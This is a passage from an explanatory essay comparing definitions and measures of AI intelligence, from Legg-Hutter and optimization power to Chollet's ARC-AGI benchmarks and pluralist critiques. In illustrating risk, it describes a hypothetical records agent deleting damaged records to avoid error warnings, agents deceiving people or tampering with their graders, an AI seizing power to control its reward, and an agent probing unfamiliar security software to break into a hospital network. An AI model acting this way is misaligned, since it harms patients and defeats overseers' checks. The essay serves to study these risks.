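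This AIXI can score close to the lowest possible intelligence on an ordinary reference machine. An ordinary AIXI can also score close to zero on a rigged measure that gives most of its weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action and rewards any other. In 2003, Hutter presented AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The 2015 paper calls it a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

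One reply is that nobody would choose these machines. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard, and the rule might not exclude the bad cases. With the 0.01 threshold, the machine that enforces a behaviour needs only about seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. An ordinary machine needs a longer program to imitate the enforcing machine if the behaviour is complicated, but not if it is simple, such as doing nothing.

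Another reply is to make AIXI explore more. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp, which eventually performs as well as possible on average, whichever reference machine it uses. But it has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it can meet this standard by falling into a trap and then behaving as well as possible inside it. Even if exploration fixes the agent, the intelligence score still depends on the reference machine.

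Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because there is always an environment where the apparent winner does worse. So anyone claiming that one system achieves goals better than another has to specify which environments count, and how much. For real systems this is often easy. A hospital choosing between two agents can test them on hospital work, and if one does better on every task the hospital cares about, it doesn't matter how the tasks are weighted.

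### Hitting small targets

Informal versions of the definition don't need a reference machine. Legg and Hutter quote the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve goals, such as money and physical strength.

In a 2008 essay, *Optimization*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of goal achievement called optimization power. It depends on the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one the system brought about. The power in bits is −log2 of that fraction, so a smaller fraction means more power.

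Suppose a school can arrange its timetable in 1,024 ways, and a scheduling program picks the one that ranks fourth by the program's preferences. Four of the 1,024 arrangements, or one in 256, are at least that good, so the program has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. A system that exerts 20 bits can reach an outcome in about the top millionth of the possibilities. The formula is the one for surprisal, with the probability being the chance of doing at least as well by picking at random.

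The result depends on whose preferences one uses. Under exactly opposite preferences, 1,021 of the arrangements would be at least as good as the one the program picked, and the program's optimisation power would be almost zero. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the result also depends on what counts as a random pick. If experienced teachers had drafted all the alternatives, a good timetable would be less surprising than if the lessons had been scheduled by rolling dice. The definition of a random pick affects this measure much as the choice of reference machine affects the Legg-Hutter measure.

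Outsiders usually have to infer a system's preferences from its behaviour, so they can easily overstate its power by choosing preferences that fit whatever it did. After thirty coin tosses, for example, one could credit the coin with 30 bits of optimization power by supposing that it wanted exactly the sequence of heads and tails that came up. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky answers that attributing preferences to something is useful only if it helps to predict what happens next. An observer who knows that Deep Blue is trying to win can predict that it will, without being able to predict its moves. Supposing that the coin wanted its first sequence doesn't help to predict the next thirty tosses.

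Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, and wants it to cover many domains. By this standard evolution is stupid. It produced butterflies, which human engineers couldn't, but it worked through millions of species and used vastly more time and material than engineers do. Legg and Hutter disagree with dividing by resources. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

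A system's total optimization power matters more for judging danger than its optimization power per unit of computing. Suppose one system exerts 20 bits of optimization power with one unit of computing and another exerts 200 bits with 100 units. The first is ten times as efficient, but the second can hit targets that the first would almost never reach. Yudkowsky treats optimization power, not efficiency, as the concept needed to discuss an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale.

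### Is predicting the next word a goal?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, uses McCarthy's definition to argue that large language models are not intelligent. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he says that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that these models have none. When Patel suggests that their goal is to predict the next token (a word or part of one), Sutton replies that this is not a substantive goal because predicting tokens doesn't change the world or affect which tokens arrive.

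Sutton adds that without a goal there is no right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward, so an agent can check its beliefs against what happens. A language model learns what a person said in some situation, but not whether it was a good thing to say. Sutton also denies that these models predict events in any serious sense, because they don't learn when something unexpected happens during a conversation.

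Patel objects that a model can predict a user's likely reply and can drop a failing approach halfway through a maths problem. He adds that models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after RL seem to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton concedes that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is special because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

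This concession matters because developers now use RL for much more than mathematics. The argument is strongest against a model that has only been pretrained, like the imagined text predictor. A model trained by RL to repair software has been rewarded for the consequences of its actions, which is what Sutton asks for, but this doesn't settle whether it has goals of its own.

Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". Legg and Hutter's framework includes environments where an agent is rewarded for correct guesses and its actions have no other effect. The text predictor could do well in these, so it would get some credit on their measure, but it would earn little in environments where it had to act. Sutton would give it no credit, though he would agree about what it can do. Sutton and Patel also disagree about an empirical question. Patel thinks language models are a good starting point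 for systems that learn from experience, while Sutton expects systems that don't start from language models to overtake those that do.

### Capable systems with the wrong objective

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a highly intelligent system can pursue a terrible goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "standard model" for the usual approach to AI, in which people specify an objective and a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve it. Russell thinks this approach is dangerous because people can't write down everything they care about. Anything they leave out doesn't count toward the objective, so the machine may sacrifice it for a small gain in something the objective includes.

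Greater ability can make a poorly specified objective more harmful. Suppose an agent moving a hospital's records to new software has the objective of transferring as many as possible without triggering an error warning. A mediocre agent transfers most of the records and triggers some warnings, which the staff investigate. A better one discovers that it can delete damaged records before the software checks them. It achieves its objective more fully, so it is more intelligent by this definition, but some patients lose their medical histories.

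An agent may also pursue the reward itself. Legg and Hutter note that an agent with complete control over its reward could simply give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They avoid the problem by having the environment determine the reward. Developers can't be sure of avoiding it, because a capable enough agent might deceive the people or tamper with the programs that grade it. In Cotra's threat model, the AI seizes power to gain control of its reward.

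On this view, the risk from an AI system depends on what it is aiming at as well as how much it can do. Yudkowsky argues in *Optimization* that a system with little power to steer events can't do much harm or good, whatever it prefers, but that a powerful one can do great harm if its preferences differ from ours, even if we call it a mere machine without real intelligence.

Tests of ability provide little evidence about a system's aims, because the tester supplies the goal. If a second copy of the hospital agent had learned to keep the records accurate rather than to avoid warnings, both copies could get the same score on a test with no damaged records. The hospital would discover the difference only when one of them found a record it could delete without triggering a warning.

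## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet distrusts tests of skill because developers can engineer a good result. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he writes that they can either build knowledge of the task into the system or train it on so many examples that hardly anything in the test is new to it. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded to run tests of machine intelligence, argues that both methods hide how well the system itself generalises, meaning how well it copes with cases its developers did not prepare it for.

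Chess misled people about intelligence. Hackett recalls in *The biggest mistake in AI research* that in 1958 three AI pioneers thought anyone who built a successful chess machine would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." Evolution never prepared people for chess, so they play it with general abilities such as memory and analysis. Programmers, however, can concentrate on chess alone and produce a specialist like Deep Blue.

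This is why Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning skills rather than having them. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places.

### The formula

Chollet's formula averages a system's efficiency over a chosen set of tasks:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ],

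where the sum runs over every curriculum C, or sequence of practice examples and feedback, that brings the system up to the required skill.

- θ is the level of skill that the task requires, and ω is the value that the designer of the measure places on reaching it.
- p(C) is the probability of that curriculum.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing from the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. If the test only repeats those examples, nothing is missing and GD is zero.
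- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts practising.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information that practice offers the system and that it does not yet have, on the same scale as P.

The last three quantities, like Kolmogorov complexity, depend on the lengths of shortest programs. A system scores well if it needs little built-in knowledge and little experience to pass a test that differs a lot from its practice.

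Suppose three systems learn to sort a clinic's letters by urgency and reach the same accuracy. GD is 0.5 for each, and each practice letter provides 0.008 of the information in a full solution. The other terms are equal, so only the final fraction affects the comparison.

| System | Practice letters | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.006 |
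| Preloaded system | 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.5 |

The fast learner scores about 80 times as high as the slow one. The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because it learns so little from each letter that the next one is just as informative, and the formula counts all 10,000. The real gap would probably be wider, because a collection of 10,000 letters is likely to include most of the kinds that appear in the test, which would lower GD for the slow learner.

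The preloaded system needed only ten letters, but its score is no higher than the fast learner's, because its designers had already supplied most of the solution. Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on results, so it would give all three systems the same score.

Someone still has to choose the tasks and their values, much as Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a scholarly dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

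### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Like the Legg-Hutter score, this one is uncomputable. As a practical substitute, Chollet created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The puzzles try to hold priors and experience constant instead of measuring them. Every puzzle assumes the same small stock of knowledge and comes with only a few examples, and developers cannot see the puzzles used for official scores.

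Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle Hackett describes, the rule is to copy all the pink squares and add a yellow one wherever it would turn an L-shape into a two-by-two square.

The tests assume what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have very early in life. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. The tests avoid words, numerals and conventions such as green for "go", because these would favour test takers from a particular culture.

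ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 on one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a handful of controls, including an undo button. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

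The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with how many people take when they are also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the model needs 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten finished each one.

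Counting actions comes closer to Chollet's formula than counting right answers, because a player gains experience of the game by acting. But it leaves out priors, so a model that had practised on a million similar games could score very well, and no one could tell from the score that practice was the reason.

The action count also does not reflect how long a model reasons between moves, so ARC Prize reports the cost of each run alongside the score. A program with enough computing power can try huge numbers of candidate answers, and the score alone does not distinguish this from quick learning. Even a very cheap program can solve some of Chollet's puzzles. Case and Danger scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 per puzzle, using a program with no neural network. Cost is only a rough guide to efficiency in Chollet's sense, though, because his formula has no term for computing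 power.

### Scores from 2020 to late 2026

AI systems scored low on the first test for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse. Their scores rose over four years from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces.

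On 20 December 2024, Chollet announced the results of OpenAI's o3, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before answering. It scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Hackett puts the price of the larger run at $456,000 for 100 puzzles, or $4,560 per puzzle. A person solves one in half a minute. The model had also trained on the public puzzles.

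ARC-AGI-2 brought scores back down. The Decoder reported in 2025 that models like o3 reached only 1–2%, and the winner of that year's contest, which limited computing costs, got 24%. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was at 89.2%. ARC-AGI-3 fell faster still. At its release the best score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these later scores, among others:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
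|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The table's September figure matches the higher of two results that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports for Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model. In the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. In a setup that used OpenAI's system for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

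The cheaper run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

In the second setup, at its highest reasoning level, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, its team found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

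### Quick learning or good preparation?

Hackett argues that contestants raised their scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests through heavy training, which Chollet had warned can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent. The 2024 prize winners trained a language model on large numbers of artificial puzzles, then trained it again on variations of each test puzzle before answering. The following year, the same method scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-2, while the winners reached 24%, mainly by making more and better artificial puzzles. Because the winning system used more training data, Hackett concludes that it was probably less intelligent than the lower-scoring one by Chollet's definition.

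Hackett sees this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Better puzzles won't solve the problem, because engineers must know something about a test to build a system for it, and whatever they know helps them guess what the test will contain.

The ARC Prize team concedes much of this for versions 1 and 2. It believes the leading models had trained on so many similar puzzles, intentionally or not, that they had little need to adapt. One piece of evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as a grid of numbers. In its reasoning, it correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention the test or its colour code.

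The team designed ARC-AGI-3 to make such preparation harder. The private games use mechanics that mostly do not appear in the 25 public ones. The official leaderboard also excludes systems built or configured for the test, because much of their skill can come from the people who prepared them. For example, researchers at Duke University wrote supporting software for Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing three of the public games. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game that the researchers had not seen, but the score stayed at 0% on another game.

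Hackett wrote before the Astra result and dismissed the new version as the old test in a different form. The result is harder to dismiss, because Astra produced notes and programs that a system only repeating memorised solutions would have no use for. While playing, it wrote down the rules it had worked out in a compact notation of its own. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program for finding its way through a maze, then added others when it met guards and moving patrols.

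But ARC Prize's analysis does not establish what OpenAI trained Astra on. In terms of Chollet's formula, the action count shows that Astra needed little experience of each game, but its priors remain unknown. Other models' scores don't settle the question either. Inkling 2 Small gets 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so doing well on the puzzles isn't enough to do well on the games. The games may need a general ability that only the strongest models have, or only some developers may have trained their models on similar games.

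Astra's two scores came from the same model, though the best runs used different reasoning levels. Most of the gap between the scores came from how the surrounding software handled the model's memory. The test therefore measures how efficiently a model and its software learn together. This is what a user cares about, but it makes it harder to say how intelligent the model itself is.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games require the same abilities as real tasks, including planning and handling novelty and ambiguity. After Astra's success, ARC Prize called the model a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world, and ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation next.

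### Chollet on goals and the time to AGI

In the 2019 paper, goals come from outside the system. A task includes a way of scoring performance, and intelligence is how efficiently the system learns to score well. Under this definition, a highly intelligent system need not have aims of its own.

*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper on a benchmark Chollet designed, lists goal-setting as one of four components of "agentic intelligence", along with exploration, modelling and planning. It describes goal-setting as identifying desirable future states without instructions, and mentions the agent's "own intrinsic drive". The test requires less, because its standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to discover what winning involves, but it doesn't have to choose winning as its goal. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a model can infer a goal,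 but very little evidence that it has goals of its own.

Hackett thinks intelligence requires a system to adapt to preserve goals it already has. He thinks training by reward replaces those goals with the developer's, as breeding does with farm animals. Sutton also considers goals central to intelligence, but thinks reward is the proper way to supply them.

Chollet has long rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, but his opinion of current AI has shifted a good deal. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents this as criticism of the industry's overindulgence in large language models. The same year, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he complained that people were "confusing skill and intelligence."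 That December, after o3, he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

By early 2026, Chollet expected rapid progress on his own tests. In a forum thread, a commenter called z7 quotes a February post in which Chollet gave ARC-AGI-3 "about one year" before models saturated it, and warned that scores would rise fast if the big labs targeted it. Models saturated it in about seven months, sooner than he predicted. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, revised in April, still said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach. Chollet was also one of the reviewers of ARC Prize's September article, which called Astra a step change but not AGI. None of these statements gives a date for AGI.

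### Coping with the unforeseen

Under the skill-acquisition definition, the most worrying systems are those that can handle situations they weren't trained for. Suppose two agents that know every published attack are trying to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital installs security software that neither has seen before. The agent that relies on stored skills tries every attack it knows and fails, while the one that learns efficiently probes the software, works out how it responds, and finds a way past it.

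The number of attempts matters here too, because each failure may set off an alarm. An agent that needs 10,000 tries to learn how the software works will probably get caught, while one that needs 20 may not. This is a reason to take high action efficiency seriously as a warning sign, even when it is measured in a video game.

Having many skills is weak evidence of this danger. A model may pass hundreds of professional exams because its developers trained it on millions of similar questions, in which case we can infer little from its results about how it would handle a profession that didn't exist during training. Such a model can still be dangerous in familiar ways, since a criminal attacking a hospital that runs outdated software may need only a well-known method.

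Judging the less familiar danger requires tracking how much practice a model needs on tasks unlike its training and whether it keeps what it learns. Some forecasts of AGI depend on whether models can retain what they learn. In the standard setup, Astra's notes lasted for only one game. Astra's success shows that a model can learn the rules of a small, fixed world in fewer moves than a typical person. Nothing in ARC-AGI-3 changes the rules while the model is still learning them, as a hospital's defenders can do during an attack.

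## Views that reject a single scale of intelligence

Systems can be scored and ranked on prediction, goal achievement or skill acquisition. Pluralists doubt that any such ranking means much, partly for simple arithmetical reasons.

Suppose a clinic tests two AI systems on diagnosis, scheduling and reading handwriting. One scores 100, 100 and 10, and the other scores 65 on all three. On a simple average, the uneven system leads 70 to 65. Someone who thinks a serious weakness should count heavily might instead multiply the three scores and take the cube root, which puts the steady system ahead 65 to 46. Both methods weight the tests equally, and unequal weights would allow many more results.

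Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think this problem has no solution. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, another about equally plausible formula will always give a very different number. Using people as the standard doesn't help much, because people have blind spots too. They have little working memory, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

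A single score would still make sense if one underlying ability explained performance on every task, as Spearman believed of people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such an ability exists. For example, human vision requires very complex processing, but it isn't clear that vision has much in common with solving verbal puzzles. A scale that leaves vision out omits a large part of human thinking.

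### One process or many

Oldenburg and colleagues call people "realists" if they believe that one universal process underlies intelligence in any system, that scientists can discover this process, and that observers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. Many researchers mix these views. For example, someone might believe in a universal process but still test each ability separately because nobody has a good universal test.

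Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Realists can reply that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good route under uncertainty, by different methods. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the observer's description.

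The two sides also interpret AI research differently. Oldenburg and colleagues' main example is the improvement that comes with scaling. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues took GPT-4's competence in many fields as a sign of early, incomplete general intelligence. In 2021 Melanie Mitchell had doubted that mastering particular tasks leads towards general intelligence at all, quoting a comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. She wrote before GPT-4 existed, so she and Bubeck's group were not interpreting the same results.

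Sudden improvements are a better example. Some abilities, such as arithmetic, seem to appear abruptly once a model is large enough, and realists have taken this as a real change in how the model reasons. But giving credit only when the whole answer is right can produce a jump by itself. If a sum takes five steps, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time will solve about 3% of sums, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve 59%. Accuracy on the steps may have risen smoothly in between. Researchers can check this by scoring each step, and a realist could accept the result.

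When a model fails, realists look for a missing component that more training could supply, while pluralists see a mismatch between human and machine thinking that engineering may never remove. Realists and pluralists therefore differ on whether such failures will last. Models now solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, so earlier models' failures on it did not show a permanent limit. Pluralists can reply that developers optimised for the test, but this reply gets weaker with each new test that developers beat.

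### If everything is intelligent

Oldenburg and colleagues also raise a difficulty for pluralism. If any way of thinking that suits a creature to its surroundings counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent explains nothing about it. They suggest that researchers instead look at how a system compares with others or affects them, including how efficient, innovative or dangerous to other agents it is.

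Giving up a single scale of intelligence may not matter much for the study of AI risk, since researchers in that field mainly want to know how dangerous a system is. But they still have to explain why one system is more dangerous than another, and they will probably refer to planning, persuasion and other abilities that people group under "intelligence".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid the difficulty by keeping a goal-based definition. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. A chess program is therefore narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard. They reject only the idea of combining performance on all these goals into one number.

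This view leaves room for superintelligence, since the choice of weights wouldn't matter if a system did better than people at every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is unlikely, because they expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI works differently from the brain. Their prediction could be wrong even if intelligence has no single scale.

### Strange mistakes

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways unfamiliar in people. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, can identify objects under a huge range of conditions, yet a change too small for people to see can make them mislabel a picture. Critics have concluded from such errors that the programs understand nothing.

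Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw a different conclusion from experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features in these pictures that people can't see. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether an AI system has broad ability.

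Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop testing for intelligence and measure generality, meaning how widely and reliably a model performs. They first define it as

E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q,

where f(t) is model M's performance on a task, from 0 to 1, and Q says how likely each task is to come up. The formula makes no assumption about what causes the performance. To show that intelligence tests can mislead, they compare ARC-AGI scores with LMArena, a benchmark of which models people prefer, and find that the model with the higher ARC-AGI score isn't necessarily the one people like better.

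Two models can have the same average score even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other makes scattered mistakes on easy ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore also measure how widely a model's successes are spread across levels of difficulty, and count a smaller spread as greater generality. Under their formula, a weaker model can get a higher generality score than a stronger one. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 2, another solves every task up to difficulty 10, and each fails at everything above its limit. The weaker model gets a generality of about 1.22 and the stronger one about 0.11, because the stronger model's successes cover more levels. Anyone using this measure would also have to report how difficult the solved tasks were.

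Someone also has to choose Q. Measuring generality avoids a dispute about what lies behind performance, but not the problem of weights.

### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, objects to the word "general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports him saying on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people only think of themselves as general. His example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't remember and search enough positions.

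Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines and could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

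LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which argues that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. Both sides may be right, since Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without these limits, while LeCun is describing what it can learn with them.

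Part of the dispute may therefore be about terminology. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as accepting that machines will eventually surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent", which many would call AGI. According to Fortune (2026), he and Hassabis also agreed on a practical question when both said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

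Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of AGI, and they would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. The proposal is close to Chollet's, but Goldfeder and colleagues reject human intelligence as the benchmark.

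Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to do best, because a fixed amount of energy spread over more tasks leaves less for each. They give the example of AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures by concentrating on that one problem. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all conceivable problems, including those where past data are no guide to the future. Real tasks often have something in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several related tasks can improve performance.

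Speed of adaptation is itself a single scale, and the proposal doesn't settle which tasks are useful enough to count. It also sets a very high standard, since a system that could learn to beat people at anything they do would be close to what others call superintelligence. Someone can therefore reject the idea of general intelligence and still expect extremely capable AI. LeCun does dismiss fears of a superintelligent AI taking over, but his argument is that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate.

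### Power instead of intelligence

An agent with permission to change every record in a hospital has more power there than a more intelligent agent that can only read them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that this kind of power, which depends on tools and institutions, matters more than intelligence. They restate the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025).

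Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that a more capable model affects society only after many other steps. Someone has to build a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish sees this as the central disagreement, because people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable model will be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't.

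Radiology shows how large the gap can be. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But Narayanan points out in the slides *AI as Normal Technology* that employment in the profession is projected to grow for decades. This projected growth is apparently not due to any identified ability at which radiologists outperform AI.

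Narayanan and Kapoor also say that human ability depends more on mastery of tools than on biology. AI is one of these tools, so when people are compared with machines, better AI can improve the performance of both. They call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Machines can far outperform people at chess because it rewards huge amounts of computation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks do. They make two testable predictions, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

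Many of the limits on an AI system's power, they say, "are (and should be) external" to it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. People can lift these limits as well as maintain them, which is why the words in brackets matter. If hospitals and banks give agents wide permissions because the agents are capable, greater capability will lead to greater power. An agent that is good at breaking into computers may also gain access that nobody meant to give it.

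### Threats that differ from use to use

Pluralists tend to worry about harms that depend on where people use a system. Oldenburg and colleagues' examples include biased software in criminal justice, misinformation and job loss. None of these harms depends on a common measure of intelligence or on a system that surpasses people at everything. For example, a biased sentencing tool can do damage even if it is useless for any other purpose.

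Uneven ability is a danger in itself. A hospital might reasonably assume that a doctor who can diagnose rare diseases can also read the date on a chart. A hospital that makes the same assumption about an AI system may not check the dates, and patients may get their treatment on the wrong day. Unevenness can also hide a dangerous ability in a system that seems unimpressive overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard.

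Pluralists therefore favour regulating AI by application, with separate rules for medical, legal and other uses. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as an example because it classifies many risks by use, although it also has rules for general-purpose models. Realists are more likely to want rules that apply once a model is capable enough, whatever its use. Narayanan emphasises resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and adapt to shocks, and argues that restricting access to AI would make any shocks more sudden.

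Regulating each use separately leaves a gap, because people can use a general agent in ways that no regulator considered. A law on medical software might not cover an office assistant that an employee starts using to sort patients by urgency.

### Do abilities rise together?

Realists can reply that the abilities of AI systems have grown together in practice, whatever is possible in theory. Dhar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac report that language models' abilities are interrelated, much as people's are. Its title leaves open whether this indicates general intelligence or only achievement. A capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, would be hard to interpret if abilities didn't rise together.

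ARC Prize's results are more recent but mixed. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but far behind on the games of ARC-AGI-3. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each scored above 93% on all three ARC-AGI tests. The November scores support the realists, but only across a narrow range of tests, because the same organisation designed all three around the same core knowledge. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, says models' reasoning keeps getting more general but they still can't learn from experience.

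Dhar and colleagues answer that abilities can rise together without a single underlying intelligence, because different tasks make overlapping demands. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar argument against Spearman in 1916. If every test draws on many small, independent skills, any two tests that share some of them will tend to give similar results. Abilities could also rise together because developers improve each one separately, as a school can raise its marks in French and physics by hiring a better teacher for each.

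Training a model in one area and testing it in another gives better evidence than a correlation does. Chinchilla, which learned mostly from text, could also compress images and speech, so some of what it learned was useful well beyond text.

Safety testers need to know how far such transfer goes. If abilities have a common cause, good results in mathematics and programming are a warning that a model may also be able to plan an attack. If developers build up each ability separately, those results tell testers much less about attack planning, so they have to test it directly. A model that can already plan and carry out an attack is equally dangerous in either case.

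## Does better prediction mean greater capability?

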